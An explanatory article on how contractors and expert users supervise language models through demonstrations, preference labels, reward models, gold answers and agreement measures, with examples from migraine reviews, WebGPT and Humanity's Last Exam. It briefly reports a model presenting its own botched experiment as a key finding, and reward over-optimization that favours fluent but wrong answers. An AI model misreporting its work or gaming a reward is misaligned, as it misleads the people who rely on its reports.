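# Human demonstrations and feedback for tasks AI models cannot yet do: contractors and expert users as supervisors

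## How people teach a model a new task

Developers build a large language model, a program that predicts text, in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that carries out tasks, and most of the human teaching happens in this phase. People write worked examples for the model to imitate, compare its attempts, or write down what a good result must contain.

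Some of these people are contractors, whom a developer pays to do tasks it sets. Others are users doing their own work, whose reactions to the model's output can become training data. Almost anyone from either group could teach a model to write a polite email, but it is much less obvious who should teach it a task that it does badly and few people can do well.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how much a model still has to learn after pre-training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name but then went on to governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, the same model after post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

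### One task through the stages of training

Suppose a neurologist wants a model to review the published evidence on whether a drug prevents migraine attacks. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) lists the classic steps of such a review: formulate the problem, search the literature, screen the studies found, assess their quality, extract their data, and analyse it. Screening means deciding which trials belong in the review, and extraction means copying each trial's doses, patient numbers and results into a table. According to *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), people who screen manually miss studies and decide inconsistently, and mistakes in manual extraction bias the final estimates.

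People first teach the model with demonstrations, which are worked examples of how to do a task. Here, a demonstration is a prompt containing the neurologist's question, paired with a review (or one step of a review) that a competent person wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on these pairs, so that each token of the person's answer becomes more probable given the question and the tokens before it. The developer doesn't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens, because the aim is to teach it to write reviews, not neurologists' questions.

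Models trained to imitate experts can compound their mistakes on long tasks. Demonstrations show what an expert does after the expert's own earlier steps. If the model makes a mistake that no expert would make, such as running a search that misses half the trials, it ends up in a situation that no demonstration covers and becomes more likely to make further mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains this with a result from robotics and control. For a task of T steps on which the model errs at a rate ε in familiar situations, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with T²ε. If an expert instead supplies the right action for situations that the model itself got into, the worst case grows only with Tε. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε is 25 mistakes and Tε is half a mistake. This result is one reason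 developers want on-policy data, which is generated by the same version of the model that is being trained.

The second stage collects preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two reviews of the same evidence, and a person records which is better. Sun and van der Schaar argue that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a full one, and that ideal answers are too expensive to collect from users at scale. Comparisons teach little when both attempts are worthless, so demonstrations must sometimes come first. Choosing well still takes knowledge. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who compared summaries by people and by models objected to doses that appear in trials but that no regulator has approved for clinical use. They also warned against repeating a claim "if the source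 was wrong". A reader without their training could easily prefer a summary that includes an unapproved dose, since nothing in the text reveals the problem.

### From preference labels to a score

Nobody can compare every draft that a model produces during training, so developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of choice:

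P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two responses to it. The left side is the probability that a person who sees x will prefer A to B, where ≻ means "is preferred to" and the vertical bar means "given". The scores of the two responses, r(x, A) and r(x, B), are each a single number that may be positive or negative. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, which makes every quantity in the fraction positive. The last expression is a shorter way to write the fraction, using the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1.

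The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. If two migraine reviews have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that the person picks the first. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%.

To fit the reward model, the developer computes a penalty for each labelled pair, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. Suppose the person chose review A. A reward model that already scores A higher by 3 gets a penalty of about 0.05, and one that scores A lower by 3 gets about 3.05, so confident mistakes account for most of the adjustment.

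Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's true score plus some random noise, and picks the response that comes out higher. Collecting many labels averages out random errors, but not errors that most labellers share. If nearly everyone who compares the migraine reviews overlooks the unapproved dose and prefers the more fluent text, the reward model will learn to give high scores to fluent reviews with unapproved doses, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce the error.

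The last stage is reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own responses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from the one they started with. Training then maximises the average score minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Training too hard against an imperfect score causes over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

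*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems rarely run this sequence only once; they keep revising the labels, the test prompts and the reward models. By Lambert's figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly from people, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. Some developers now train a set of specialist models first (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil their skills into one final model. People therefore write a much smaller share of the demonstrations than they used to. But existing models can only demonstrate what some model can already do, so human supervision adds the most on tasks at the edge of what models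 can do.

### Where a program can do the judging

Developers don't need the reward model for some tasks. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result against the correct one. A proof checker verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Either can score a model's attempts as right or wrong without a human judge, at almost no cost, as many times as training requires. Lambert calls training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 used it on about 10,000 prompts, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then made it central to training its R1 model, repeating reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving. People still pose the problems and write the tests.

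Most tasks have no such test, as Sun and van der Schaar point out. A program can confirm that a trial in the migraine review exists, or that a column of figures adds up, but it has no rule for deciding how far to trust a trial that a third of its patients left early. Even in programming, a check may cover only part of the job. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from a team under Xinping Lei, places coding agents in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for whether a change fixes the fault, yet fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

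Most of the tasks that models still cannot do in late 2026 have no clear check for success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that rates tasks by how long people need to finish them. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. The same models did poorly on tasks where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

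The research group Epoch AI saw a similar split when it tried models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the leading models met 65% of it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. One model ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The range of tasks that models can do is also changing, and Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the trial because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

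Medical literature reviews are on that boundary. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), itself a review of a machine-learning method, describes otto-SR, a system whose developers used it to reproduce and update a full issue of Cochrane reviews, which many doctors treat as a standard of reliability. It also describes AgentSLR, the subject of *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), which tested five leading models on each stage of an epidemiological review. The models did worst at extraction and were not reliable enough to work unsupervised. That test dates from March, and later models may well do better. Still, when *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* used Claude Opus 5.5 for its own extraction this autumn, the model worked under written rules and an author led each round.

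### Hard to do, hard to judge, slow to judge

People tend to call all of these tasks "hard", which runs together three properties that call for different remedies.

A task is hard to do when few people or models can produce a good result. A person or program that can't do the task may still be able to judge the result. For example, finding a formal proof of a difficult theorem may take years, but a proof checker can then verify it mechanically.

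A task is hard to judge when a person can look carefully at the result and still not know whether it is good. For example, a migraine review that leaves out three unfavourable trials reads as well as a complete one, and only somebody who knows the trials exist, or who repeats the search, will notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar problem with AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, and the reviewers were models, but human judges have the same difficulty noticing missing text.

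Other results just take a lot of time or work to judge. A patient person who can read a trial report can check an extraction table against sixty of them, but it might take a week. Sometimes people have to wait much longer, since it may take three years to become clear whether a new research direction was a good choice.

One review can contain all of these difficulties, in different steps. What a developer should pay for depends on the difficulty. Better demonstrations help when a task is hard to do. When a result is slow to check, extra hours from the same people will fix the problem. When those people cannot judge the result at all, extra hours do little, and the developer needs someone who knows more.

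### Who the supervisors are

The people who might fill that need differ in how much they know about the subject and in whether the task is their own.

| | Someone else set the task | The task is the person's own |
|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge of the subject** | generalist contractor | ordinary user |
| **Professional knowledge** | hired expert | expert user |

A contractor is anyone paid to produce demonstrations or judgments on tasks that someone else set. A hired expert is a contractor the developer chose for their professional knowledge. An expert user has the same kind of knowledge but uses the model for help with real work, and any training data is a by-product.

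A neurologist might grade a model's answers to set questions about migraine for an hourly fee one day, and ask the model about a patient in the next room on another. The neurologist has the same medical knowledge on both days, but the first task is the developer's and the second is the neurologist's own. On the paid day, the neurologist follows the developer's instructions and compares two answers side by side, and the developer gets a clean label whether or not either answer would have helped anyone. On the clinic day, the neurologist knows things about the patient that the prompt leaves out, has a reason to care whether the answer is right, and may see in a month whether the treatment worked. But a doctor with a patient waiting has no reason to grade anything, so the developer may get only a thumbs-down or a record that the doctor deleted a paragraph. The deletion is called implicit feedback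 because it comes from what a user does and not from a rating.

Developers already collect both sorts of signal from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to its reward signals, then withdrew the update within days. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that reviews scientific papers and gathered feedback on 1,360 of its reviews. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1. Many users also reported acting on individual comments by marking them as addressed, which is information a like does not provide.

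## Writing the instructions and the gold standard

Contractors work on tasks that someone else sets, so the developer has to define the task before paying anyone to do it. For a task that no model can do yet, there may be no written description of a good result, and the specialists who do it well may never have had to explain how they judge a result. Projects often stall at this stage, before anyone has produced a demonstration.

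In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagreed about whether AI could take over much of their own research. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano were hopeful, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that any system able to do the important parts would already be dangerous. Ought, which was developing a research assistant called Elicit, raised the possibility that some of these people had different kinds of tasks in mind. One might be thinking of summarising papers, and another of inventing new theories. Ought therefore announced the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered money for precise descriptions of individual tasks.

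### From an idea to a set of gold answers

One step of a migraine review is deciding how far to trust each trial. To write instructions for this step, the developer first chooses the inputs, which are reports of migraine trials. These should include awkward cases, such as a trial that a third of the patients left early or one that the sponsor stopped ahead of schedule, because instructions written around tidy trials will fail on them. Next, someone who knows the work writes a few example outputs, ideally before anyone drafts the instructions, because people often discover what they want only when they try to produce it. The draft then explains what an assessment must cover and what to do in doubtful cases.

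Several people apply the draft instructions to the same trials without consulting each other, and the developer studies the cases where they differ. Suppose the draft tells them to mark down trials with "high dropout", and some of them mark down a trial that lost 18% of its patients while others don't. They may have different numbers in mind, and a stated threshold would fix that. Or they may disagree about whether dropout matters much when both groups in the trial lost patients at the same rate. A threshold would make their answers match in that case too, but it would hide a disagreement about medicine.

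The developer revises the draft instructions and tries them on new trials, since people who have discussed the old ones will tend to agree on them whether or not the revision helped. Once few disagreements remain and the developer understands them, the developer sets a gold standard, the answers to treat as correct. The developer will test the model against these answers, and may also hide some gold-standard items among contractors' ordinary items to see who is working carefully.

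### What Ought asked for

Ought required each task to have a context, an input type and an output type. The context described the intended user and their goal. "Summarise a paper" would be too vague, because a researcher sharing a paper's main insights with colleagues needs a different summary from a student deciding which papers to read. Contributors could also restrict the information available to the model. One of Ought's own examples asked for new ideas on a research problem and excluded the results of an earlier prize for such ideas, because the model could have copied them.

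Each task also needed 2 to 20 instances, each pairing a specific input with an ideal output. Ought wanted the instances to specify the tasks, and expected to collect much more data later to train and test models on the best tasks. A person can work out a task from a few examples by using general knowledge to fill in the rest. A model that struggles with the task has much less knowledge to draw on, and 20 examples don't show it which of their features matter. If all 20 ideal outputs happen to be one paragraph long and praise the paper's method, the model may learn to copy the length and the praise.

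A few examples can be enough when a model can nearly do the task already. One contributor taught Elicit to give "obvious but useful advice" and posted the training data, which was ten everyday problems with a short reply to each. Presumably the model could already give advice, and the examples only had to show which kind.

Ought offered $200 to $2,000 for each task it accepted. It promised more for extra instances and for tasks with other merits, such as helping with the hardest parts of alignment or including a way to generate many more examples. At two instances for $200 or twenty for $2,000, the rate was $100 per instance. If a contributor built on someone else's task, the two would share the prize.

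One contributor proposed that a model should list the background concepts a reader needs for a given paper, then tried to write some examples and found the process "really difficult". Two problems came up that were not visible in the task's one-line description. The contributor was unsure whether to put the paper's central concept first or the concept with the most prerequisites, which in one case appeared only in a footnote. The contributor also realised that a concept's prerequisites depend on how the paper uses it, so the concept's name alone might be too little input.

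Another submission shows how two competent people could write different good outputs. The model receives an abstract alignment proposal and a description of a real machine-learning system, and has to explain how the proposal would change the system. In the first example, the proposal is to penalise complexity in a "reporter", a network that answers questions about what another network has learned. This is tricky because a network's architecture largely determines its complexity. The contributor's main answer was to compare reporters with different architectures and penalise those with more weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. The contributor also listed a possible alternative: count only the weights that are not zero, so that training pushes the network to use fewer non-zero weights.

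The first answer changes how a developer chooses a network, and the second changes how the developer trains it. Both are reasonable, but a grader whose only gold answer was the first might well mark the second wrong. For the next instance, the contributor accepted any project from a published list "or something similar". Developers can handle such tasks by storing several gold answers or grading against a rubric.

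### Measuring how far people agree

When several people try out the instructions, the developer needs to know how well they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who ticked boxes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree. The chance rate, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but their judgments of individual items were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

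Suppose two neurologists each pass or fail the same 100 assessments of migraine trials:

| | Second neurologist passes | Second neurologist fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First neurologist passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **First neurologist fails** | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 items, so p_o is 0.80. Each passes 70% of the items. By chance they would both pass an item 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

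Now suppose that each neurologist passes 90 items and that they still agree on 80. Both pass those 80, and each fails 10 items that the other passes. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. Because the two never fail the same item, a developer trying to catch bad work would learn almost nothing from their labels.

Kappa measures only consistency. Two neurologists who share the same mistaken belief can have a kappa of 1.

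*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI worked hard to get contractors and researchers to agree when training models to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier project, the two groups had different ideas of quality, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the contractors liked and the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. They gave contractors detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking how often the contractors' choices matched their own.

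The contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, with a standard error of 2 points. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Assuming random choices between two summaries would agree half the time, the kappas are about 0.54 and 0.46. Further instructions would probably not have helped much, since the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed no more often with each other.

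The definition still left some choices open, such as how much length to accept for better coverage. The trained models wrote longer summaries than people did. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models over the human-written reference summaries fell by about 5 points, though people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Reference answers can be weak in other ways too. In a standard news dataset, the contractors preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and the researchers who checked generally agreed.

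In a recent medical study, physicians agreed with each other about as often as OpenAI's contractors agreed with its researchers, but the two figures differ after correcting for chance. The study used HealthBench, which tests how well models answer health questions and for which physicians judged whether responses met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of items, and two raters with that pass rate would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is a little under 0.4. HealthBench's developers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, on a different measure.

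Experts disagreed in their own work long before they began grading models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examining breast biopsies reached 75% agreement overall and 48% on one borderline diagnosis. In field trials of a psychiatric manual, the kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had structured criteria.

### When the gold answer is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI gathered from specialists. Contributors had to show that leading models got their questions wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) told reviewers to look for precise questions with a single, objectively correct answer, but didn't require them to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

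That last requirement can greatly increase the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models answer 90% of questions correctly, the models miss 95 of the 950 sound questions. They also appear to miss nearly all of the other 50, because they can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as its author. The organisers keep the roughly 145 questions that the models appeared to miss, and about a third of those have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions. The real exam's proportions were surely different, but the same effect applies, and it grows as models improve.

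FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed answers that looked wrong when it tested its agents on the exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using one of its agents and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (FutureHouse's own estimate was 29%) and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

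One question was how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse concluded from the relevant US standard that the one-hour limit applied to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspected that the mistake came from a misleading slide in a presentation available online. A model that interpreted the standard as these experts did would lose the point.

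Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

A rule like that produces many false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of good questions, at least one will object to about 14% of them, while two or more will object to fewer than 1%. Requiring a second objection avoids most of these mistakes, but it also misses errors that only one reviewer knows enough to spot. The two sides therefore disagree less than the figures of 29% and 18% suggest, and neither figure is exactly an error rate, since dissenting experts and published papers can both be wrong. Phan and colleagues argued that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level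 tests and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include questions where only the explanation was faulty, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. A draft model proposes tokens, and a target model accepts a proposed token t with this probability:

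min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

P_target(t) and P_draft(t) are the probabilities that the two models assign to the token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key put it below 1 because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers depending on how they carry out a calculation. That variation comes from the hardware and isn't a property of the algorithm, so a model that worked out the right answer lost the point.

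Wrong keys can even put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. If w is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often the model matches a wrong key, then:

measured score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches 5% of the wrong keys scores 73%. A model that gets only 85% of the correctly keyed questions right scores higher, at 76%, if it shares the question writers' misconceptions often enough to match 40% of the wrong keys.

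When Zhai and colleagues ran eight leading models on the corrected exam, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. Some of this gain may come from their method, since they used models' answers to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs, though experts made the final decisions. Even so, errors in the original exam probably caused many of the models' apparent mistakes.

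Wrong answer keys do more harm in training than in testing. If a developer rewards a model for matching a wrong key, a correct answer gets no reward, and the updates push the model towards the question writer's mistake.

### Which disagreements better instructions can remove

Some gold answers are wrong, and others reflect one reading of an unclear question. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) found both in a test of how well models remember details from long conversations. One gold answer put two events 15 weeks apart, although their dates were 81 days apart, which is less than 12 weeks. Seven others were borderline. One of these was a total of $720, which included a $500 workshop fee from outside the period in question. Two models included the fee, and a third left it out, answered $220 and was marked wrong. The auditors first classed this gold answer as a plain error, then reclassified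 it as borderline after rechecking the data. One more sentence in the question, saying which payments to count, would have removed the ambiguity.

HealthBench allows a larger test of how much clearer wording can reduce disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians marked which of its prompts were uncertain because they lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and which were uncertain because the medical question was open. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. For example, if physicians would otherwise split on 20% of cases, they would split on about 39%. Open medical questions made no measurable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01. This is surprising, but possibly physicians who know the evidence is mixed can agree that a good response should mention this.

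Still, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians wouldn't have helped much either, since removing the votes of the seven who deviated most lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from particular cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the language of the criteria explained much of it. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses, and split on those in between. Clearer instructions take little effort and are worth having, but this evidence suggests that most of the disagreement would remain.

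How much an expert can settle also depends on the subject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at first, they judged 60% of the mathematics answers right and 37% wrong, so few were uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% were clearly right, and most of the rest were uncertain. Some of those may concern open questions, and others may only have needed a specialist whom the team didn't have.

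A developer can often find out why experts disagree by giving them the missing context and each other's reasons, then asking them to judge again. If they now agree, the instructions were incomplete, and the developer should add whatever changed their minds. If they understand the question the same way but still cite different evidence or weigh the same risks differently, rewriting the instructions won't help. The developer can then accept several answers, record how the experts split, or leave the item out of the gold standard. Choosing one answer would train the model to treat an open question as settled.

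## Collecting demonstrations when the model fails

Once a developer has instructions and gold answers, it can have the model attempt the task and ask people to judge the results. This works badly if every attempt fails. For example, a model asked to search a medical database for migraine trials might write commands that the database rejects. A neurologist could still say which of two rejected searches looks more sensible, and the developer could train a reward model on that label. But the reward model would only learn to distinguish bad searches from slightly worse ones, because its training data would contain no searches that work.

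Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong scores can teach a model nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. In the simplest version, training encourages or discourages each attempt according to its score minus the group's average. If 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, the success gets about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so every difference is zero.

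### The chance of at least one success

If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that n attempts include at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so more than 98% of groups are wasted. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The developer could instead pay for more attempts, but an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts at a 0.1% success rate, compared with 7 at 10%.

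The training signal keeps growing after the first success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) counts how many pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt training can contrast. With 16 attempts, one success gives 15 pairs, and eight successes give the maximum of 64. This count gives only an intuition, but earlier experiments also found that models learn most from problems they solve about half the time.

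Small models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half of the problems in a popular mathematics training set, even with 32 tries at each. Adding easier problems to the training made the model worse at hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, it succeeded on 13.6% of its attempts at them. When the researchers mixed in 1,000 easy problems, its success rate on the hard ones fell to 2.2%, because training kept improving the model on problems where it already earned rewards.

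Developers of game-playing systems had the same difficulty. A program that plays Go at random almost never wins, and Sun and van der Schaar note that AlphaGo's developers used human play to get it started.

### What a demonstration records

Demonstrations differ in how much of the work they capture.

| Form | What the developer receives | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written ideal answer | A question and a finished answer, such as a summary of the migraine trials | How the writer found and chose the evidence |
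| Reasoning trace | The intermediate steps in words, such as why one trial deserves less trust | Steps the writer takes without noticing |
| Recording of software use | Screen images with clicks and keystrokes, such as a database search | The reason for each action |
| Finished work files | A manager's request and the document that answered it | Drafts, conversations and abandoned approaches |

Developers often choose a form of demonstration based on cost. Qu and colleagues say it is prohibitively expensive to collect reasoning traces from people that are as long as those models now produce. Finished work files cost very little to collect because they already exist.

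### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) shows how demonstrations and preference labels work together. The OpenAI team wanted GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. GPT-3 could already read and summarise text, but it couldn't yet use the commands for the team's browser, so at first there were no usable answers to compare.

The browser worked entirely in text. At each step, the model received a summary of the question, the current page and its earlier actions, and replied with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it had collected enough quotes, it wrote an answer that cited them. Contractors did the same task through an ordinary graphical window, and the software stored their actions as commands. With minor exceptions, they had the same information and possible actions as the model, which matters because a model can't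 learn to imitate a choice that depended on something only the person could see.

Contractors spent roughly 1,550 hours producing 6,209 demonstrations, at about 15 minutes each, and roughly 3,600 hours making 21,548 comparisons, at about 10 minutes each. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The best model learned from the demonstrations, then wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to answers from the same model without the selection step 68% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50% against the people it imitates, so the model probably beat the demonstrators because of the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

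More demonstrations would have improved the model only slowly, since doubling their number raised its average reward score by about 0.13. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means people would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 53% of the time.

### Recordings and work files

Newer recorders capture work in ordinary desktop software. The one built for *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs in the background on a contractor's own computer. It stores screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and menus on the screen. The team collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

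A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of events, so the software merges key presses into typed text and reduces mouse movements to clicks and drags. It also pairs each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. In a later screenshot, the pointer would already be over the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

*CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 55 hours of expert screen video, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. That averages 20 seconds per task, which is enough to show how to insert a table but not how to plan a report. Some developers avoid hiring demonstrators. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer a user's action from the screens before and after it, then used it to extract more than 53,000 demonstrations from internet videos. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks and typing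 from screen-recorded tutorials in a similar way. Both approaches work only if someone has recorded the task, which is unlikely for much specialist work.

For longer tasks, developers have turned to work that people did in their jobs. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload such work. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, each submission pairs a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. OpenAI wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, slides or code, not summaries. It intended the project to compare AI with human workers, but the pairs could also serve as demonstrations.

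Many of these files belong to an employer or client who never agreed to share them. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information, but each contractor has to decide what is confidential, and the employer has no chance to check. Removing names may not be enough, since a slide about an unannounced merger can identify the companies without naming them. Heavier editing protects the employer better but makes the example less useful. If a contractor replaces all the figures in a financial model, the file may no longer show why the analyst chose those assumptions.

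OpenAI also accepted invented examples if they were realistic. Shopifreaks' newsletter article *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a larger effort, Project Stagecraft, in which 3,000 to 4,000 specialists write simulated tasks for hundreds of occupations. Each specialist develops a persona, sets goals and deliverables, and writes the prompts. Invented tasks don't expose employers' files, but they may be tidier than real ones. A person who makes up a request knows what the answer requires and can easily include all of it, while real managers often leave some of it out.

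### What imitation gets wrong

A model that imitates people also copies their mistakes, such as a dose that a neurologist took from the wrong column. The simplest remedy is to remove bad examples. Another is to keep them and label what went wrong. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) tested this second approach in a simulated grid world where agents find and move objects. Some agents trained on about 12,000 perfect demonstrations of each task. Others trained on about 4,000 perfect demonstrations and 8,000 containing random mistakes that a planning program then corrected, along with written comments on the actions. The agents that received comments did significantly better on new combinations of objects and instructions. Those comments came from fixed rules with full access to the simulation, whereas comments on a migraine review would need an expert's time.

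Demonstrations also omit the steps that experts take without putting them into words. A recording shows that someone opened a menu but not what they were looking for. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on their recordings, it completed only 4.4% of tasks on a standard computer-use test. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out plausible reasoning for each step, and changed how the model stored its history and what other data it trained on. Their largest model later reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. The added reasoning can't explain the whole gain, though separate experiments suggested that it was an important part.

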